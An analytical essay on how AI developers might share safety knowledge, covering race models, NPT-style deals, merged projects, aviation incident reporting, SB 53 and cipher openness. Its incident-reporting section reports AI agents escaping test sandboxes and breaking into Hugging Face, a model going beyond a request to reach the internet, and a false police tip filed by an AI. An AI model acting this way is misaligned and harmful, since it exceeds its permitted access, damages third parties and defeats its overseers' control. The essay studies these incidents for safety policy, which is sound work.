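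Equal knowledge may also not end the contest. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that when releasing first brings an advantage, companies may release too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. Gan assumes that all developers finish on the same day, but real companies with identical findings could still skip the last month of testing to release first. Choi and colleagues also find the opposite distortion, in which companies hold back and let a rival experiment first.

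Pooling safety findings is much easier to ask for, but it does less in Gan's model. Gan doesn't model a safety pool directly but does vary how much knowledge a month of safety research produces, which is roughly what a pool would increase. Raising that yield by a quarter would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But because racing is now safer, developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. Across the higher yields Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Spending more on safety has the same problem, and so would the White House accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety audits but doesn't limit their speed.

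That is still a gain, and most of it remains, but better safety research doesn't end the race. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion. In one version of their pacing model, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development.

### How the number of developers matters

In Gan's formula, the hurdle rises with the number of developers, from 5.0% for two to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each newcomer reduces every developer's share of the danger and adds a rival whose prize the others might take. But each newcomer also brings its own computers, so it isn't clear how much of the extra risk comes from competition and how much from more AI research.

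*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which a fixed pool of resources is divided among firms. Each firm splits its part between safety and speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work). Dividing the same pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. This model and the previous one differ in most details but agree on this point, which is some reason to take it seriously, though both assume that being first is worth a great deal.

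The second model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

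More computing power per firm always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because a firm that has room for both speed and safety will pursue both. With more firms than that, it makes AGI more dangerous. A policy that only restricts computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with three or four firms if the critical number is higher than that, but the model doesn't show whether it is.

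Models differ on how rivals respond when one firm holds back. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, which might leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps anyway, a little restraint by one developer makes the others speed up.

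### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader might prefer to share some of its knowledge with one rival if that rival agrees to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal between two states. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period.

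Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without having to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

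Whether they will agree depends on the gap. In one numerical example:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning.
- If it is two behind, both sides accept the deal.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries.

Oddly, the deal needs high stakes. In the example, losing the race lowers a developer's payoff by 4 per period. If losing lowers it by only 1, the leader refuses the deal whatever the gap, because the loss it risks by racing is too small to justify sharing its discoveries. In other versions of the model, a wide gap is no obstacle. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

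Paying the laggard to stop sometimes works, even in some cases where sharing discoveries doesn't. But a laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the first payment. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. The deal can survive even when one side can't observe what the other is doing, but only under some conditions, such as when the breakthrough is far off.

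Stafford and Trager's deal is nearly the reverse of Gan's proposal. It depends on a delay, because the leader would not sign without a secure lead. Gan proposes immediate publication, which works by eliminating the lead, so any delay makes it less effective.

Their model for the deal is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that did not have it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between countries with the technology and countries without it. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967 onwards, and the final treaty of 1968 obliges its members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge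 for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and advises countries on preventing reactor accidents and guarding fuel against theft.

Countries shared reactor technology, training and safety advice, and never bomb designs. But the same knowledge can help a country build a bomb. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

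India had not joined the treaty, so its test is stronger evidence against giving help without conditions than against the treaty's bargain. Most of the main suppliers drew that lesson and afterwards required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. North Korea is a harder case for the treaty's defenders, because it joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

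The statistical evidence is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and eventually acquire weapons. One of those studies, by Fuhrmann, also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither pattern proves much about cause, because governments that already want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and signing the treaty requires little sacrifice from those with no interest in weapons.

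About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Stafford and Trager credit this partly to the offer of civilian technology and partly to American and Soviet security guarantees to allies. They note that the historian Swango disagrees, arguing that the United States had no commitment in 1968 to help countries that renounced weapons, and that it shared technology with some countries outside the treaty anyway. The record fits the claim that offering technology in return for renouncing weapons can help win signatures. It is much weaker evidence that the offer, rather than alliances or lack of interest, kept countries from building bombs.

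A further difficulty with AI is that the leader would be handing over an earlier version of the technology it wants the laggard to stop building. A nuclear power reactor and a bomb, by contrast, are different objects, and inspectors can measure the fuel that would have to move from one to the other. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a unit of AI knowledge, but suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date.

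### One project instead of several

The most complete form of pooling is a merger. Advocates often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that countries founded together when particle accelerators became too expensive for any one of them. The name covers quite different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for merging the leading AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European project controlled by its member countries, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as possible early partners.

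A merger reduces the number of racers, while a new public laboratory adds one, as Europe is doing so far. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund a single frontier model. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won and plans an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Portugal's science foundation, FCT, puts the prize at up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's jointly financed supercomputers for one year. This is pooled infrastructure, but hardly enough to change the leaders' pace. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public entrant can make the race safer by encouraging private firms to be careful too, but this assumes that the firms have to take the entrant seriously as a competitor.

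In Gan's formula, a full merger sets *N* to 1, which ends the contest and lowers the hurdle to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. The practical arguments for a merger are about money and control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the main companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have firms the United States needs, such as the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that dominate parts of the chip supply chain. With a clear lead, the project could take its time over testing.

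Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely American one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. Belfield presents these rankings, which are one person's judgements, as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more sceptical. It accepts that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain them and teams inside the project might compete with one another. Competition also has some benefits, because rival companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

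The research organisation's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. No competitor could match the project's systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. Without competition, the project would also have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. In the worst case, a small group could use it to seize control of a country. The project could have rules against all this, but the organisation asks what would stop it from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

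Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly ran communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone, but major decisions such as releasing a model would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members. The founding members would also have physical controls. Each could shut down the data centres with a kill switch, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders agreed.

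A missing decryption key is harder for a government to ignore than a rule. But the proposal calls for splitting the weights only if that is technically feasible, and half of the computers would be in the United States. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes another safeguard, making the arrangement explicitly temporary.

The effect on theft is harder to judge. A single project gives spies fewer security systems to attack and has more money to spend on each. It is also a more valuable target, and one successful theft would give away everything. Forethought's 2024 analysis suggests that a merger would probably keep out ordinary criminals better but do less against China, which has the skill to try and would have a stronger motive. Another worry is spies from allied countries, such as Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet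 Union. Belfield's answer is to put the computers in the United States under American security.

Whether a merger slows the race may depend on China's reaction. A larger Western lead would leave more time for caution, but China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing more, or blockading Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. Belfield thinks an allied project would look less threatening than an American one, because a surprise attack is hard to keep secret among a dozen governments and companies. The allied project could also show China edited versions of its risk assessments. The Intelsat plan would also reward restraint, as the NPT did. Countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that nobody will use the technology against their sovereignty. China would have to believe that promise without holding one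 of the keys that the plan gives to founding members.

The two Forethought papers reach different, tentative conclusions. The first considers a single Western project probably harmful on balance, while the second considers a well-designed international project the best feasible option. Others reject the premise that safety requires fewer developers. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, and wants a public research commons with enough computing power to work near the frontier. In the race models, such a commons would count as another competitor, though it would have less to gain from being first if it didn't sell products.

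Forethought's 2024 analysis also mentions a compromise. A central project would do only the initial, most expensive stage of training and safety tests, and would then have to give several private companies access to models close to its best. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. Only one Western organisation would push capabilities forward, but customers could still choose between suppliers. The arrangement would work only as long as somebody could hold the central project to its limits.

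## Sharing reports of accidents, near misses and threats

A developer can tell its rivals how its system failed without handing over its research or joining a merged project. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it did harm or was a near miss, meaning it could have done harm but didn't. Developers can also exchange threat reports about people who try to attack or misuse their systems.

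Suppose ten airlines fly the same type of aircraft, each encounters a certain fault about once every ten years, and one encounter in five ends in a crash. If the airlines don't share their experience, each has to encounter the fault before it knows to fix it, so there are ten encounters and, on average, two crashes. If the first airline to encounter the fault warns the others at once and they all fix it, there is only one encounter, and the average falls to 0.2 crashes.

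A slow warning loses some of this benefit. If it takes six months to arrive, the other nine airlines will encounter the fault 0.45 times between them, on average, before it does (9 airlines × 0.1 encounters a year × half a year).

A single event can look like bad luck, and people may need to see three similar events before they recognise a pattern. If each airline has one such event every ten years on average, an airline working alone will wait about 30 years for the third, by which time the people who remember the first have probably retired. Ten airlines that pool their reports will wait about three years.

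All this assumes that the airlines have the same fault. Reports are worth less to a developer whose system works differently.

### How aviation collects reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

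The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report hazards, but they were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and has received about two million since it began.

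NASA protects the people who write to it by removing names and other identifying details before it releases a report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. This leniency doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Reporters fill in a standard form, which makes it easier to find similar events at other airlines and airports. Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports and can telephone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA can't order anyone to make changes, but when the reviewers spot a hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else could fix it. NASA also publishes many of the anonymised reports in a public, searchable database.

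Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard is a poor guide to how common it is. Flight recorders help because they also capture things that a crew didn't notice or didn't mention. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began to pool recorder data from ordinary flights, together with safety reports, in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. More than 40 airlines contribute, and together they operate nearly all US airline flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the data. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. An airline can compare itself with the industry but can't look up a named competitor.

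The Commercial Aviation Safety Team decides what to do about the hazards. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions set it up in the late 1990s. For each type of accident, its experts list possible remedies and estimate each one's cost and how much it would reduce the risk. The members then agree to carry out the most worthwhile ones and use flight data to check whether they work.

### How much of the improvement came from sharing

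The safety team aimed to cut the risk of dying on a US airline flight by 80% in ten years. The FAA calculated that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 killed 50 people, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another major crash, although two passengers died in separate accidents in 2018 and 2019.

The FAA credits the 83% fall to new aircraft and regulations as well as to the safety team. Flying had also been getting safer in the rest of the world for decades. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that the worldwide risk of being killed, per passenger boarding, fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

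These causes are hard to separate even in principle. One of the first remedies the safety team adopted was a device that compares an aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and warns the crew about high ground. The FAA made the device compulsory on airliners. If it prevents a crash, then technology, regulation and the study of pooled accident records have all contributed.

Sharing probably made a real contribution to the 83%, but its size is unknown because nobody has compared two similar groups of airlines, one with pooled reports and one without. The evidence about particular hazards is better. Pooled flight data have shown terrain warnings clustering on the approaches to certain airports, a pattern that a single airline might easily have missed, and the FAA has changed routes in response.

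A more recent accident shows what happens when nobody acts on the data. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes, found 85 occasions in roughly the previous three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically there. The FAA already had the data showing this but had not moved the helicopter route.

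### What the leading AI companies tell each other

AI's nearest equivalent is the information-sharing agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and ways to corrupt training data.
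- **Threats**, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and clues about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help create biological weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or operate without human control.

None of the three is specifically for accidents, although the flaw behind an accident could fall under the first. The Frontier Model Forum explains in its May 2026 brief that recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as testing their models or improving their safeguards.

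Such a rule can stop a company from building a rival's technique into a product, but the company will still know that the rival's model has a new ability. A report about a capability of concern is therefore the kind of warning in Ding's model that also reveals progress. Leaving out the sender's name would help less than it does in aviation, because a report to NASA could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, while only a few companies could have built a frontier model.

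In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to prepare guidance and test data for prompts that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Its May brief said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

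Neither document gives the number of reports or describes any improvement. Outsiders can't check whether other members had the same flaw that one company reported, how quickly they fixed it, or whether some members receive far more reports than they send. Companies have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until every affected company has dealt with it, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many reports the members exchanged last year and how long the repairs took.

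By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to use the Forum for a more commercial purpose, detecting Chinese competitors that were copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In this method, called distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the ability at much lower cost.

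In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, gave Congress a safety reason for stopping distillation. Meserole argued that it copies a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share.

The safety argument is reasonable, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if it were false, because cheap copies take their customers. This mixed motive doesn't make the exchange harmful, and may be why it works. All the members gain when one of them identifies an outsider who is attacking them all. By contrast, a company that reports its own model's misbehaviour suffers embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its rivals learn from the report without suffering either. The members' success at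 sharing information about threats is therefore weak evidence that they would be as open about accidents.

### What the law requires developers to report

Governments have begun to require reports of the worst incidents.

| | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to whichever authority is appropriate |
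| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| European Union, since August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The California Legislature set the state's deadlines in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53. The law firm Fisher Phillips says New York's shorter deadline was one of the most contested points in the negotiations. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws.

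California and New York are close to having a common format for incident reports. New York will ask for the same four things as California, according to the insurance publisher IRMI: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. These details are enough to alert an official, but an engineer at another company would need to know much more about how the failure happened to avoid repeating it.

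The bigger limitation is how bad an event has to be. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident involving the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
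- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. An airline required to report only fatal crashes would not have had to report the United flight in 1974.

Other developers may also learn little from the reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law. The exemption protects the companies that file them, much as NASA protects pilots. Officials may forward the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list rival developers as recipients. Under the provisions reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary once a year from January 2027. A developer could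 therefore wait most of a year to learn from an incident, and the summary may combine it with others.

In the EU, developers don't routinely have to share what they learn from an incident with the rest of the industry either, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). Reports made under the legal systems can therefore reach a government without reaching other developers who might have a similar incident. The Forum's members can warn each other, but they can do so without telling the public.

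### Could earlier sharing have prevented the 2026 break-ins?

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents being tested by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without supervision. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability in an environment it believed was isolated, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them with the test. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

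A California official told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, publish its own account and let in outside investigators.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. KQED reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off test environment and send a message. The model succeeded, then went beyond the request by finding a way to the wider internet. Mission Local reports that OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents in May. Reuters later connected the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month.

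Sharing the May warning would probably have done little for OpenAI, which already had it. The company's problem looks more like the FAA's at Reagan National, where the information existed but nobody had done enough about it. This is uncertain because the outside investigators examined only 18 days in June and July and agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the failure.

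Other companies had more to gain. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) traced its cases to a misconfiguration that had connected a supposedly simulated test to the real internet. As in the example of the ten airlines, several companies were giving similar agents similar tests, and more than one was wrong about how well it had sealed the test off.

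If OpenAI had told the rest of the Forum about its May problem straight away, its rivals would have had a reason to check their own test environments well before the Hugging Face attack became public. That could have prevented any later break-ins if the rivals had taken the warning seriously. OpenAI may have sent such a warning, but the Forum's exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether no warning reached the rivals or they ignored one.

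Smaller incidents have become public slowly. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), published on 10 October, lists a false tip about an unsolved murder that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The tip was treated as spam and never reached detectives. The timeline also lists apparently unsuccessful attempts by AI agents to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce reported these to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first. It noticed similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently say whose agents were responsible.

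If nobody knows which company an agent belongs to, a report about it may never reach the people who can correct it. Aviation rarely has this problem, because an airliner has a registration number painted on it.

### Whether near misses should be compulsory

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

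GovAI, a research organisation, proposes the most detailed changes. Developers would have to report near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, and developers would have to preserve specified data for the investigators. GovAI also proposes making agents easier to trace to their owners, checking that companies carry out repairs, and sharing the lessons with the whole industry. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for what they disclose.

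The Frontier Model Forum disagrees about near misses. Its May brief, published before the break-in became public, favours voluntary channels for reporting them. The Forum fears that a broad legal duty would bury important reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. It also warns that companies will hold back from a private exchange if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report.

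American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while people report most less serious events to NASA voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends a similar combination for AI. The Forum can fairly cite the NASA reports as proof that people will disclose near misses voluntarily.

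But the Forum's own channel lacks two features that help NASA's system work. Pilots and mechanics can report to NASA without asking their employers, whereas in the Forum the companies exchange the information. NASA also doesn't compete with or regulate the people who report to it, while a company that reports to the Forum is informing its rivals.

California also lets members of the public submit incident reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who has only seen an AI agent do something odd in a test would struggle to meet that standard, though a pilot could report a similar event to NASA in an evening.

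## Whether designs open to outside inspection are safer than secret ones

If developers let outsiders examine how a system works, someone may find a fault before it does harm, but people who want to exploit the fault may find it too. Encryption is a good field for comparing open and secret designs because engineers have built both kinds of ciphers (methods of scrambling messages) for similar jobs.

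### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret that the sender and receiver share. An army that loses a key can change it the same day. If its security depended on keeping the design secret, it would have to replace every cipher machine it owned once the enemy learned the design.

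A cipher can satisfy the principle even if its design is secret. The argument for publishing the design is that determined enemies will probably learn it anyway, by buying or stealing a device, so secrecy mostly hides it from people who would have reported a flaw.

Whether a public cipher design is safer than a secret one depends on how long the cipher stays in use. Suppose a cipher has a hidden flaw. If the design is public, friendly researchers take an average of two years to find the flaw and hostile ones take four. If the design is secret, friendly researchers take an average of 100 years, because hardly any of them can look, and hostile ones take 20. Assume also that a discovery is equally likely at any time, and that the danger ends if friendly researchers find the flaw first. Over 28 years, the chance that hostile researchers find it first is 33% with the public design and 68% with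 the secret one. Over five years, the chances are 33% and 22%, so in this example secrecy is the better choice for a cipher that will soon be replaced.

These numbers are invented, but real ciphers tend to last for decades.

### How a public contest chose AES

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted to replace DES, the American encryption standard since 1977. DES keys were 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys, and critics had warned since the 1970s that a rich attacker could try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

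NIST invited candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) from around the world. Entrants had to publish their designs, explain where the constants in them came from and let anyone use the winner free of charge. Fifteen candidates from about a dozen countries qualified, and NIST invited everybody to attack them. Other cryptographers presented a break of Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the same conference where its designers introduced it. After a year NIST cut the field to five, and the remaining teams kept looking for weaknesses in one another's designs. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it made the cipher a federal standard.

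AES now protects most web traffic, and the US government allows it for top-secret documents. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The best-known shortcut against the 128-bit version, from 2011, is about four times faster than trying every key, but still takes roughly 10³⁸ steps.

The reviewers of AES missed a weakness. NIST's final report judged that the time one of the cipher's operations took would not reveal information. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein showed that on ordinary computers it could, and programmers had to change how they wrote AES software. Experts had spent thousands of hours on the mathematics of the cipher and far fewer on the programs that would run it.

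### Ciphers that outsiders couldn't examine

The European phone industry developed A5/1 in 1987 to encrypt calls on GSM mobile phones, and kept the design secret. A rough description leaked in 1994, and in 1999 researchers recovered the whole design from a phone. Within a few months, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had worked out how to break the cipher with an ordinary personal computer. By then, well over 100 million people were relying on it.

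TETRA is the most widely used police radio system outside the United States, and railways, ports and power companies use it too. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995. According to Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, anyone could read the standard, but only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see the encryption algorithms.

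In 2021 researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue began to extract the algorithms from a radio. They found five vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and spent more than a year and a half privately warning police forces, manufacturers and governments. They announced the vulnerabilities in July 2023, 28 years after the standard appeared.

The worst flaw was in TEA1, a version for commercial users and export. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key, which should give about 10²⁴ possibilities, but one step in the cipher cuts the effective key to 32 bits, or about four billion possibilities, which a home computer can try in minutes. Midnight Blue concludes that somebody weakened the cipher on purpose, most likely to satisfy the export controls of the time. The researchers repeated the attack on a laptop from 1998 after defenders of the design suggested that 32 bits had been enough in the 1990s.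 They have no hard evidence that anyone used the flaw, but using it to eavesdrop would have left no trace.

In Industrial Cyber's *Midnight Blue reveals TETRA:BURST zero-day vulnerabilities, exposing TETRA radio communications*, Jos Wetzels, a founder of Midnight Blue, blames the vulnerabilities on a breach of Kerckhoffs's principle. TEA1 does breach it, because the cipher protected its users only while its workings stayed secret. DES also had a short key, but its users could see this and critics could campaign for a replacement, whereas TEA1's users thought they had an 80-bit key.

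ETSI has since published the algorithms. Midnight Blue had advised TEA1 users to add a separate layer of encryption, and in 2025 it reported that one product sold for this purpose also shortened its key, from 128 bits to 56.

The comparison with AES somewhat overstates the case against secrecy. Some governments wanted phone and radio ciphers that they could break, and engineers who helped write the GSM standard have said that British officials pressed for a shorter key. Secrecy made such weaknesses easier to hide but did not cause them. Secret ciphers also tend to get public attention only when they fail. Skipjack, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed in secret and declassified in 1998, has resisted attack reasonably well. Outside cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher. Skilled designers who want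 a secure cipher can build one in private, though their customers have to trust that it is secure.

### Published designs with unexplained numbers

Publication didn't prevent the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG, but inspection exposed it in little more than a year. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method of producing the random numbers that encryption software turns into keys. NIST published it in 2006 with two constants that nobody had properly explained. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could also have kept a secret number for predicting the output.

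But NIST left the method in its standard, and RSA Security kept it as the default in one of its products. NIST did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the NSA. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats the backdoor as a fact, though the NSA has never confirmed it.

The affair also cast suspicion on another set of numbers from the NSA. In 2000 NIST published a group of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that websites use to prove their identity. The NSA had set a constant for each curve by choosing a number called a seed and putting it through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable output. Nobody can pick a curve and work backwards to a seed that produces it. But an agency that knew of a secret weakness in a small fraction of curves could have tried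 seeds until one produced a weak curve.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says the NSA supplied the seeds for the FIPS 186-4 elliptic curves "with no explanation or justification". In 2019 NIST told a researcher, Steve Weis, that it had no documents on the subject, according to correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best clue came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who remembered hashing a joke about deserving a pay rise, and people spent years guessing at the wording.

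In October 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model found how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves had been produced in less than half an hour. The NSA had used an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. For P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to check the result.

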